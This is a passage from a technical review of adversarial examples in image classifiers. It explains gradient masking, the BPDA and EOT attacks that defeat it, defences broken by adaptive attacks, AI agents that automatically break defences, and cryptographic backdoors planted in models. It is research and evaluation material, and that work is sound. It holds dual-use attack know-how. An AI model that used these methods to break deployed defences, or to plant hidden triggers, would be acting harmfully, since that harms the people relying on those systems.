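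Pan also measured how well the training loss indicates the collapse. Pan started from a running average of the model's recent parameters, which was still robust, and moved gradually towards the collapsed parameters. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but robustness to PGD fell by 69% to 77%. These two sets of parameters closely match the two solutions that Tramèr and colleagues described, which have nearly the same training loss but very different robustness. Pan argues that the parameters drift from the robust solution to the collapsed one because nothing in the training loss pulls them back.

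Other researchers describe the change differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a particular answer. On that account, the network learns to react to the pattern the attack adds instead of to the picture. The three explanations may be compatible, since the earlier one concerns the network's parameters and these two concern what it has learned to recognise.

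One-step training doesn't always fail. Eric Wong and two co-authors showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse, although Tramèr and colleagues had a poor result with R+FGSM. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the best one-step methods kept about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A strong version of multi-step training kept 50.49% but took two to three times as long.

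Some newer methods still collapse occasionally. Over three runs in the benchmark, a method called ELLE averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 8.82 and 25.27 points. If two of the runs went equally well, the third must have scored about 37% under PGD and about 3% under AutoAttack. PGD would then have greatly overstated that model's robustness.

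Pan's own remedy is to check accuracy under PGD after every epoch and return to the averaged parameters if it has dropped by more than eight points. The training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this check and in none of four runs with it. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The check also relies on PGD, and in one failed run the model's accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images even though the model had lost its robustness on the test images.

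This evidence shows that ordinary training can produce a model that defeats FGSM but has almost no robustness. A black-box attacker could do better against such a model than a tester who relied on FGSM. Most of the evidence doesn't directly show that black-box attackers do better, though, because it compares a weak white-box attack with a stronger white-box one.

### Nine defences and a substitute trained on their answers

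In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences published from 2018 onwards, whose designers had mostly concentrated on white-box attacks. The strongest attacker they consider has all the original training images but replaces their labels with the defence's predictions. The attacker trains a substitute model on this relabelled data, then runs six white-box attacks on the substitute, including FGSM and PGD. They call this an adaptive black-box attack because the substitute adapts to the defence's predictions. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works.

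They measured each defence by how much it improved on having no defence:

A = D − V

D is the percentage of adversarial images that the defended model labels correctly, and V is the percentage for an undefended model under the same attack. If the undefended model gets 40% right and the defended one gets 60%, the gain, D − V, is 20 points. Mahmood and colleagues consider a gain of less than 25 points marginal.

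The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. The attack is MIM, which is similar to PGD except that each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. Figures marked "average" are averaged over attackers who have between 1% and 100% of the training images, and the other figures are for an attacker who has all of them.

| Defence | How it works | Gain on CIFAR-10 | Gain on Fashion-MNIST |
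|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones | several classifiers, each with its own secret image transformation, must agree | 66.7 points | 80.9 points |
| The Odds are Odd | rejects images whose logits react unusually to added noise | 31.9 points | 2.3 points (average) |
| Barrage of Random Transforms | applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order | at least 12 points | more than 25 points for some versions |
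| Feature Distillation | compresses the image with a modified form of JPEG | 13.8 points | generally negative |
| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks | about zero | 8.8 points (average) |
| Error Correcting Codes | gives each class a code word instead of a single output | negative | 6.8 points (average) |
| Distribution Classifier | classifies the spread of outputs from randomly altered copies | not significant | not significant |
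| Ensemble Diversity | trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes | slightly negative | about zero |
| k-Winner-Take-All | keeps only the largest signals in each layer | zero or slightly negative | zero or slightly negative |

On each collection, only two of the nine defences gained 25 points or more. Buffer Zones did so on both, The Odds are Odd only on the colour photographs, and Barrage of Random Transforms only on the clothing images.

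The k-Winner-Take-All result most closely matches gradient masking. The network's output jumps when the set of largest signals changes, which disrupts attacks that follow the gradient. Its designers also expected it to resist attacks built on substitute models better than ordinary networks do, but Mahmood and colleagues found no such advantage.

The more successful defences lowered the model's accuracy on clean images. Buffer Zones lowered it by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. A version of Barrage of Random Transforms with six kinds of transformation lowered it by 15 points on Fashion-MNIST. A version with ten kinds had a clean accuracy of only about 48% on CIFAR-10, and in most of the tests it labelled fewer adversarial images correctly than the undefended model did. Since A is measured only on adversarial images, a defence can have a high A and still greatly reduce clean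 accuracy.

The gains for Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd may also partly reflect a weaker attack. Both defences can refuse to label an image that looks suspicious, and the attacker can't use an unlabelled image to train the substitute. A poor substitute produces poor adversarial examples even if the defended model is no less vulnerable, so a different black-box attack might have done better.

Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that query the target repeatedly about a single image. They argued that even a little randomness can stop these attacks, and that gradient masking can stop those that use scores. This is a reasonable way to choose an attack that works on many defences, but the results therefore cover only transfer attacks.

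The study also ran no white-box attacks of its own, and relied on the original papers for evidence that these defences resist them. Those papers used various models and settings, so the difference between their white-box results and the study's black-box results isn't meaningful. Florian Tramèr and three co-authors had already used adaptive white-box attacks to break several of the nine, including The Odds are Odd, Ensemble Diversity, Error Correcting Codes and k-Winner-Take-All, all four of which had resisted only the white-box attacks that their designers tried.

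### Compressing the image first

More recently, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of attack on the same defended models in *Keep It Real*. The defences compress an image and rebuild it before passing it to a classifier. Compression removes fine detail, and the hope is that it also removes the attacker's changes.

Two of the compressors, both neural networks, behaved very differently. Hyperprior is designed to keep the rebuilt image close to the original. CRDR has a setting that also makes the result look like a natural photograph, even if this means inventing plausible details, such as the texture of leaves. The table shows how accurately a ResNet-50 classified photographs after they passed through each compressor, under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

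| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| White-box: gradient through the compressor and classifier | 78.72% | 23.92% |
| "Black-box": gradient through the classifier alone | 27.16% | 57.36% |
| Gradient through an imitation of the compressor | 0.02% | 26.64% |

The study uses "black-box" in an unusual way. Its attacker doesn't know the compressor exists but has the classifier's gradient. In effect, this is a transfer attack with an exceptionally good substitute, the target's own classifier. A company's customers wouldn't normally have access to that classifier's gradient, so the 27.16% figure doesn't measure how well Hyperprior would withstand an attacker limited to queries.

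Even so, with Hyperprior, the attacker who used the gradient of the whole system barely lowered accuracy, while the attacker who ignored the compressor cut it by more than 50 points. Räber and colleagues confirmed that Hyperprior's gradient was useless by replacing it with random noise in a 400-step attack on 5,000 images. Accuracy was 79.18% with the real gradient and 78.74% with the noise.

Of the eight compressors or compressor settings that Räber and colleagues tested at this budget, only Hyperprior showed gradient masking on this scale, with the attack on the bare classifier doing more damage than the attack through the whole system. With ordinary JPEG compression, by contrast, accuracy was 60.76% under the attack on the bare classifier and 5.19% under the attack through the whole system.

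CRDR held up better than Hyperprior when the attacker used suitable gradients, but testing it with only ten steps of PGD overstated its robustness. On a sample of 5,000 images, its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 24.36% after ten steps to 10.86% after 50 and 6.46% after 400. At 4/255, the high-realism setting kept 19.22% accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 7.68% for the low-realism setting. The high-realism setting's higher clean accuracy (62.02% compared with 46.14%) accounts for only part of that difference.

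Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction provides real robustness and that gradient masking doesn't explain it. Real robustness seems plausible for small budgets. Their conclusion about gradient masking is less certain, because they also found that the loss was much more uneven with CRDR than without it, at both realism settings. Adding CRDR to eleven leading models from RobustBench, which were already robust, lowered the accuracy of every one.

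### Better white-box attacks on the same defences

Where researchers also ran a better white-box attack on one of these models, it did at least as well as the black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried 20 transfer attacks from other models on the adversarially trained Inception v3, and the most effective made it mislabel 40.8% of images. The least-likely-class version of R+FGSM, which uses the model's own gradient once, raised that to 64.8%. For Hyperprior, the attack through an imitation of the compressor cut accuracy to 0.02%, compared with 27.16% for the attack on the classifier alone. So neither model was truly secure against white-box attacks but weak against black-box ones.

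We can't tell from these studies how common the problem is, because researchers chose many of the defences because they were prominent or seemed likely to be flawed. A small gap between white-box and black-box results also doesn't prove that a model is robust. If Papernot and colleagues had tested only the model trained at 0.3, and only with an attack budget of 0.3, they would have seen almost no gap between FGSM on the model and FGSM on the substitute, but they couldn't have inferred from either result how well the model would resist PGD.

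## Can a white-box attacker overcome gradient masking?

A white-box attacker can usually overcome gradient masking. An attacker who knows how the defence works can compute a more useful gradient on a slightly altered version of the model, instead of using the one backpropagation returns, and then check the resulting images on the real model. This is an adaptive attack, and if the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt again.

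Athalye and colleagues gave a technique for each of their three types of obfuscated gradients: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

### Approximating a step that has no gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) computes the model's output as usual in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces any step that has no useful derivative with a similar function that has one.

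Many defences clean the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. Cleaning shouldn't change an image much, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In other words, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original.

Suppose the toy cat-or-dog classifier rounds every pixel up to the next tenth, like the staircase function described earlier. Rounding doesn't change the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), but backpropagating through the rounding step gives a zero gradient. BPDA skips that step during backpropagation and recovers the gradient's signs (−, +, −). One FGSM step then changes the image to (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). Rounding doesn't change this image either, and the model classifies it as "dog".

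Athalye and colleagues found that attackers should normally use the replacement only on the backward pass. Using it on both passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another, probably because the classifier's gradient is then computed at an image that the real classifier never receives.

Treating the slope as 1 works badly if g changes the image a lot. The attacker can instead use a neural network that imitates g, as Räber and colleagues did against the Hyperprior compressor.

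### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman and three co-authors designed thermometer encoding to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on linearity. The defence replaces each pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, 0.62 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. The code is constant within that range, so its derivative there is zero. But lowering the pixel by 0.031, from 0.62 to 0.589, changes the code to 1111100000.

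For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.62, this gives 0.52, 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and four zeros. Rounding each entry up to a whole number recovers the thermometer code. (Their paper says to round down, which would turn every entry into zero and must be a slip.) The six positive entries each have a slope of 1 with respect to the pixel, and the others have a slope of 0. By the chain rule, the pixel's gradient is therefore

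∂L/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂τ₁ + ∂L/∂τ₂ + … + ∂L/∂τ₆

If the sum is negative, the attacker lowers the pixel. The sum is a crude estimate of the gradient because, with a budget of 0.031, only the sixth entry can change. The other five terms are irrelevant but can still give the sum the wrong sign. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly inaccurate gradients like this one still lead to adversarial examples over many steps.

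Buckman and his co-authors had built their own white-box attack, which worked directly on the codes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, it left a thermometer-encoded model with 50% accuracy. BPDA left it with 0%. They had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, and the results for that model show how much the choice of white-box attack matters:

- their own white-box attack left 80% accuracy;
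- a transfer attack from an ordinary adversarially trained model left 67%;
- BPDA left 30%.

Anyone who saw only the first two results might have concluded that the model resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. The designers reported the 67% figure in their own paper, so evidence of a problem existed before anyone else attacked the defence.

The encoding also made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded model had trained on examples from a comparatively weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

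### Averaging over the defence's randomness

Against a defence that transforms each image at random, Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over many runs:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is a random transformation, E is the average over all of them, and t₁ to tₙ are the ones the attacker samples.

In the toy model with a random ripple, averaging 30 runs cuts the chance of a wrong sign for the first pixel from about 40% to about 1%.

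Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed randomly enlarging each image and then placing it at a random position on a blank background. An image 299 pixels wide could grow to at most 330 pixels, on a background 331 pixels wide, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and left an Inception v3 classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible, but an attacker can draw a fresh sample at each step instead of trying every combination. EOT, which samples this way, reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.031, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model mislabelled the image ten times out of ten.

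Stochastic activation pruning is a defense that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Its original evaluation used an attack with a single gradient step. Expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging ten gradient samples per step, cut the defended network's accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

### Changing variables

If a defence cleans images in a long loop that makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that it wouldn't change. This means finding a differentiable function h such that

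g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

and then adjusting z instead of the image. The attacker substitutes x = h(z), the loop drops out of the calculation, and the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation.

Defense-GAN protects a classifier of handwritten digits using an image generator, G, that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of a digit. Given an input, the defence searches for the z whose picture is closest to it and classifies that picture instead. One white-box attack looked for a z whose picture was close to the original image but got the wrong label. It found such pictures, and a perfect search by the defence would have passed them to the classifier unchanged.

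Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect, though, and didn't find the attacker's images. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of images, so some of Defense-GAN's robustness seems to have come from the inaccuracy of its search.

PixelDefend also has a long cleaning process, but attacking it didn't require reparameterisation. The defence uses a model of natural images to rebuild its input, and its designers had dismissed attacks through the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed. A BPDA attack that treated the cleaning step as having a slope of 1 cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%.

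### The nine defences of 2018

The defences in the table all come from one case study, in which Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Because the papers were selected this way, the results are better evidence of how common the problem was than a collection of known failures would be. The table gives each defence's accuracy after their attacks. The rows aren't comparable because the datasets and budgets differ.

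| Defence | How it works | Main attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into codes | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | high-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomly switches off units | EOT | 0% |
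| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | rebuilds the image with a model of natural images | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a generated one | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | gradient-based attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on examples made on an earlier model | gradient-based attacks | 15% |

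The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of them as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Including local intrinsic dimensionality among the six is slightly unfair, because its designers said they hadn't meant it as a defence.

The claims for both forms of adversarial training held up. Gradient-based attacks succeeded on many images, as expected when the gradient is useful, but didn't push accuracy below the reported figures. The cascade version's reported accuracy was only 16% at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70%. That claim held up because the designers had tested their model with a strong attack and reported the poor result.

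### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of researchers who tested their own defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own.

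One of the thirteen was k-Winner-Take-All, which makes a network's output jump when the input changes slightly. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. They had tested it with gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, but not with attacks that query the target. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that the gradient was valid only in a tiny region around each image, so they estimated the average slope over a region about as wide as the perturbation budget. Their attack used two million random probes per image, 20,000 at each of 100 steps, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. They describe it as a black-box method, but they used their knowledge of how the defence worked to choose the method and decide how widely to probe.

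The Odds are Odd, which detects adversarial examples by adding noise and watching how the logits change, needed a different idea. PGD produces images on which the model is abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images so close to the decision boundary that noise flips their labels. The detector catches both. Its designers had also combined PGD with EOT, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture xₜ from another class and searched for a small change that gave the original image the same logits, z, by minimising

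‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

The classifier always mislabelled the results, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. Once Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT to this new objective, the detector caught none. Averaging over the randomness doesn't help much if the attacker averages the gradient of the wrong quantity.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" broke thirteen defences without new mathematical tools, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must be tuned to each defence.

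### Defences broken since 2024

The same thing has kept happening. The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, then combines the scores from several of its layers using a rule called CrossMax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) adds one improvement at a time to a standard attack. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

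| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single improvement came from removing CrossMax, which the attackers could do only because they knew it was there.

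A standard attack can also fail when the gradient is perfectly good. Dummy-class defences give a classifier two outputs for each class, a real one and a dummy, and count both as the same answer. A cat-or-dog classifier would have outputs for "cat", "dog", "dummy cat" and "dummy dog". Training teaches it to put adversarial pictures of cats into "dummy cat", which the system then reports as "cat". AutoAttack tries to raise any other output above "cat", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", which does the attacker no good. To succeed, an attacker must satisfy

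max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) < max(z_dog, z_dummy dog)

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lowers the outputs for the true class and its dummy class at once. The attack reduced the measured robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence on CIFAR-10 to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack.

Defences that add random noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model have taken longer to assess. The best-known one, DiffPure, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later researchers computed the gradient through every step, combined PGD with EOT, and estimated its robust accuracy at about 46.84%.

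Even that gradient is hard to compute correctly. Storing the whole calculation takes too much memory, so attack software usually saves the intermediate images and recomputes each step while working backwards. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all earlier implementations of this method. For example, rounding could make the recomputed steps differ slightly from the originals, and some software ignored part of the input's influence on the result. With the errors fixed and up to 128 random samples per gradient, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Part of this drop comes from a stricter test, which counts an attack as successful if any of several cleaned copies gets the wrong label. Kassis and colleagues also reduced robust accuracy to about 0% with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, but they limited how different the image looks instead of using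 the usual ℓ∞ budget.

Researchers disagree about whether to attack randomised defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over all of the defence's randomness. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that this averaging can misdirect an attack, and proposed concentrating on the most vulnerable random outcomes. Kassis and colleagues found that such refinements made attacks weaker than ordinary backpropagation with correct gradients.

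Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, describe BPDA as ineffective against diffusion defences when the attacker treats the cleaning step as having a slope of 1. They instead computed the gradient through a more convenient diffusion cleaner and averaged it with EOT. At a budget of 4/255, the resulting images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against other cleaning methods, including filters and compressors. All the systems shared one classifier, whose gradient the attacker had, so an attacker without access to the classifier would probably do worse.

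Simple cleaning methods do no better in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents on 60 adversarially altered pages. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An attacker who knew about the defence reduced accuracy to 8.3% with JPEG compression and 12.1% with added noise.

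### Can software write adaptive attacks?

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) partly automated adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had claimed nobody could do. They noticed that these attacks reuse the same parts. Their program first looks for layers to remove or replace using BPDA, then tries combinations of attack algorithms, loss functions and settings, including EOT. They ran it on 24 defences. On ten, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. But the program could only combine parts that people had given it, and Yao and colleagues thought that finding truly new attacks could not yet be automated.

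Language models can write new code, so they aren't restricted to a fixed list of parts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, asked AI agents to break 51 image defences using the researchers' original code, along with 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. A break meant cutting accuracy to less than half its clean level. Each agent worked through four stages, and the best agent on the original code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far with the 51 defences:

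1. run the defended model on an image (31 defences);
2. make the model differentiable (22);
3. carry out a working FGSM step (13);
4. extend it to a successful PGD attack (11).

Some of the failures at the last stage involved obfuscated gradients, and the agent never found the right fix for them. It could run a standard attack but couldn't yet adapt one to get around the obfuscation, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018.

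The results improved within months. In the study's final version, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in their original code. A group of agents together broke 37% of these and 87% of the exercises. Current models can probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, given a library of existing attacks and a program for scoring new ones, devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The 2020 claim now looks too strong, although I know of no comparable recent score for image defences.

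### What a failed adaptive attack is worth

Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the changed image is within the budget and running it through the model. A failed attack has no similar check, because the model may be robust or the attackers may have chosen the wrong loss, used too few samples or made a programming mistake. The thirteen defences had flaws that their own designers missed, and several teams of specialists missed the errors in the diffusion gradients.

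Mistakes in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

The work is also slow. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 varied papers that proposed defences and came with code, but managed to run the code for only 46 of them. Most of the rest needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Someone who gives up because the code won't run has learned nothing about the defence. Athalye and colleagues also point out that making an attack take longer, say ten seconds instead of one, does not make a defence more robust.

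The result for the CRDR compressor from the previous section is uncertain. Räber and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on its high-realism setting, and the true gradient usually worked best or nearly best, which suggests that it is useful. At a budget of 16/255, however, an attack through an imitation of the compressor sometimes did better than the true gradient, and a better imitation might do more damage.

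Failed attacks are stronger evidence that a defence works when many independent teams have tried to break it. Researchers have been attacking adversarial training since 2017, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, although it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and doesn't protect against kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Most new defences have been tested against only one or two attacks, often by their own designers.

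## Can a model resist black-box attacks and still fail against white-box ones?

A model can resist black-box attacks and still fail against white-box ones, as a constructed example shows. A developer starts with a classifier that gives the right label everywhere within the perturbation budget. The developer picks 128 pixel values and a random 128-bit string, stores both in the classifier's parameters, and adds a rule that makes the classifier give a wrong label if the lowest bits of those values match the string.

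Setting the lowest bit of a pixel value changes it by at most one step, or 1/255. Every image therefore has an adversarial example well within the usual budget of 8/255, so the true robust accuracy is zero. An attacker who has the model's parameters can read the string, set the bits and succeed on the first try.

Without the parameters, the attacker has to guess, and each query has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of matching. At a billion queries a second, trying half of the possible strings would take about 5 × 10²¹ years. The attacker can't use the scores to improve a guess, because one with 127 correct bits gets the same scores as one with none. A substitute trained on the model's answers wouldn't learn the string either, since none of those answers would depend on it.

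PGD would fail even if the attacker had the parameters, because the rule has no useful derivative. A white-box attacker can succeed by reading the file instead.

### Secrets that the parameters don't reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar example, in which a dishonest company trains a model for a client and plants a hidden trigger in it. In the simplest version, the network divides its inputs into n groups, checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values, and compares the results with n stored bits. An input matches all n bits by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who can read the network can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group.

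Their second version uses a digital signature, which needs a secret key to produce but only a public key to check. The network contains the public key and changes its answer when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Someone with every parameter can see that the network checks for signatures but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, can't feasibly produce one. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea to images by hiding the signature in the image and using a separate circuit to override the network's output.

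For some simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given all the parameters and training data. A model could therefore resist every white-box attack that an outsider can feasibly run and still have an adversarial example close to every input.

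These flaws are deliberate, whereas the errors of ordinary models are much easier to find by querying. A defender who relies on an attacker's limited access therefore has to make the model's answers less useful, detect the attacker, or train the model to resist transfer attacks.

### Adding noise

The simplest way to spoil the answers is to add random noise to each query before classifying it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse how this affects an attacker who estimates the gradient from scores. The estimate from one random direction u becomes

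ĝ = [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u

where f is the margin, μ is the size of the attacker's probe, ν is the size of the defender's noise, and v₁ and v₂ are fresh random directions that the attacker doesn't see. The protection depends on the ratio ν/μ. In a linear model such as the toy cat-or-dog classifier, the noise in each comparison is typically 1.4 · ν/μ times as large as the real difference.

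Noise the same size as the attacker's probes isn't enough to stop the attack, because the attacker averages over many directions. When both sizes were 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed. The defender can add more noise, but this lowers clean accuracy. The attacker can respond with larger probes, but these give a less accurate gradient. Increasing the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rates of NES and Bandit, another score-based attack, from about 5% to 23% for NES and 26% for Bandit.

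The attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly and average the answers. A hundred repetitions cut the noise to a tenth but use a hundred times as many queries. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, which is plausible if the service strictly limits queries. Their main theorem supports this less than it may seem, because it gives an upper limit on the queries an attacker needs, and a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the attacker needs more.

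In tests by Javeri and colleagues, input noise reduced the Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 99.38% to 80.52%, and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

### Altering the scores

A defender can instead keep the label and falsify the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query, say, from 0.5 to 10. In the toy model, the original image has a cat logit of 0.4, and lowering the first pixel by 0.1 reduces it to 0.1. If the random number is 0.5 for the first query and 10 for the second, the reported probability of "cat" rises from 55% to 73%, and the attacker wrongly concludes that the change was a mistake.

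An older defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), uses no randomness. It adjusts the logits so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave, which traps attacks that accept only changes that lower the loss. *Random Logit Scaling* also presents an attack on AAA, called Pendulum. After a set number of failed attempts to lower the loss, the attacker tries to raise it instead, then switches back after the same number of failures in that direction. This gets the attack past the false peaks in the loss and increases its success rate by more than 35%.

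The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues tries to choose the most misleading scores it can. Let y be the model's real probabilities and ỹ the ones it returns. Let f be the gap between the two highest probabilities in y, and f̃ the same gap in ỹ. The defence looks for the ỹ that solves

minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩ subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The constraint limits how much the probabilities can change in total. With ξ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the defence can move up to 25 percentage points of probability from one class to others.

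The exact problem is circular because the slope of f̃ depends on the answers for neighbouring images, and the defence would have to solve the same problem for each of those. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the false logits change with the pixels in the same way as the real ones. The defence then works in four steps.

1. Compute J, the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels.
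2. Compute the most misleading direction for the logits z, which is −JᵀJ∇_z f.
3. Search for probabilities within the limit whose gap has a gradient as close as possible to that direction.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a different class has come out on top, swap its probability with that of the original top class.

The table gives the success rates of four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

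| Attack | No defence | Random Logit Scaling | AAA | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 99.38% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% |
| SignHunter | 98.97% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% |
| Bandit | 98.03% | 25.11% | 38.08% | 28.12% |
| BruSLe (changes few pixels) | 79.78% | 51.77% | 66.78% | 38.59% |

Gradient Confusion did best against three of the four attacks and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On a vision transformer that classifies larger photographs, AAA did better than Gradient Confusion in three of five tests.

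The defence adds about 15% to the running time and makes the scores less reliable for honest customers. Over 1,000 photographs, the total change to the probabilities averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25. Both figures exceed the supposed limit of 0.5, presumably because the rescaling and swapping happen after the search. The averages for the other defences ranged from 0.11 to 0.33.

Why the defence works so well is less clear. For ten sample photographs, the average angle between the true and false gradients ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°. At any angle below 90°, a small step down the false gradient still lowers the true margin. Javeri and colleagues prove that an attacker who tries tiny random steps misjudges at least a fraction θ/180° of them, where θ is the angle. At 50°, that is at least 28%, so the attacker could still judge up to 72% correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the angles don't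 establish what causes the protection.

### The same labels, the same adversarial examples

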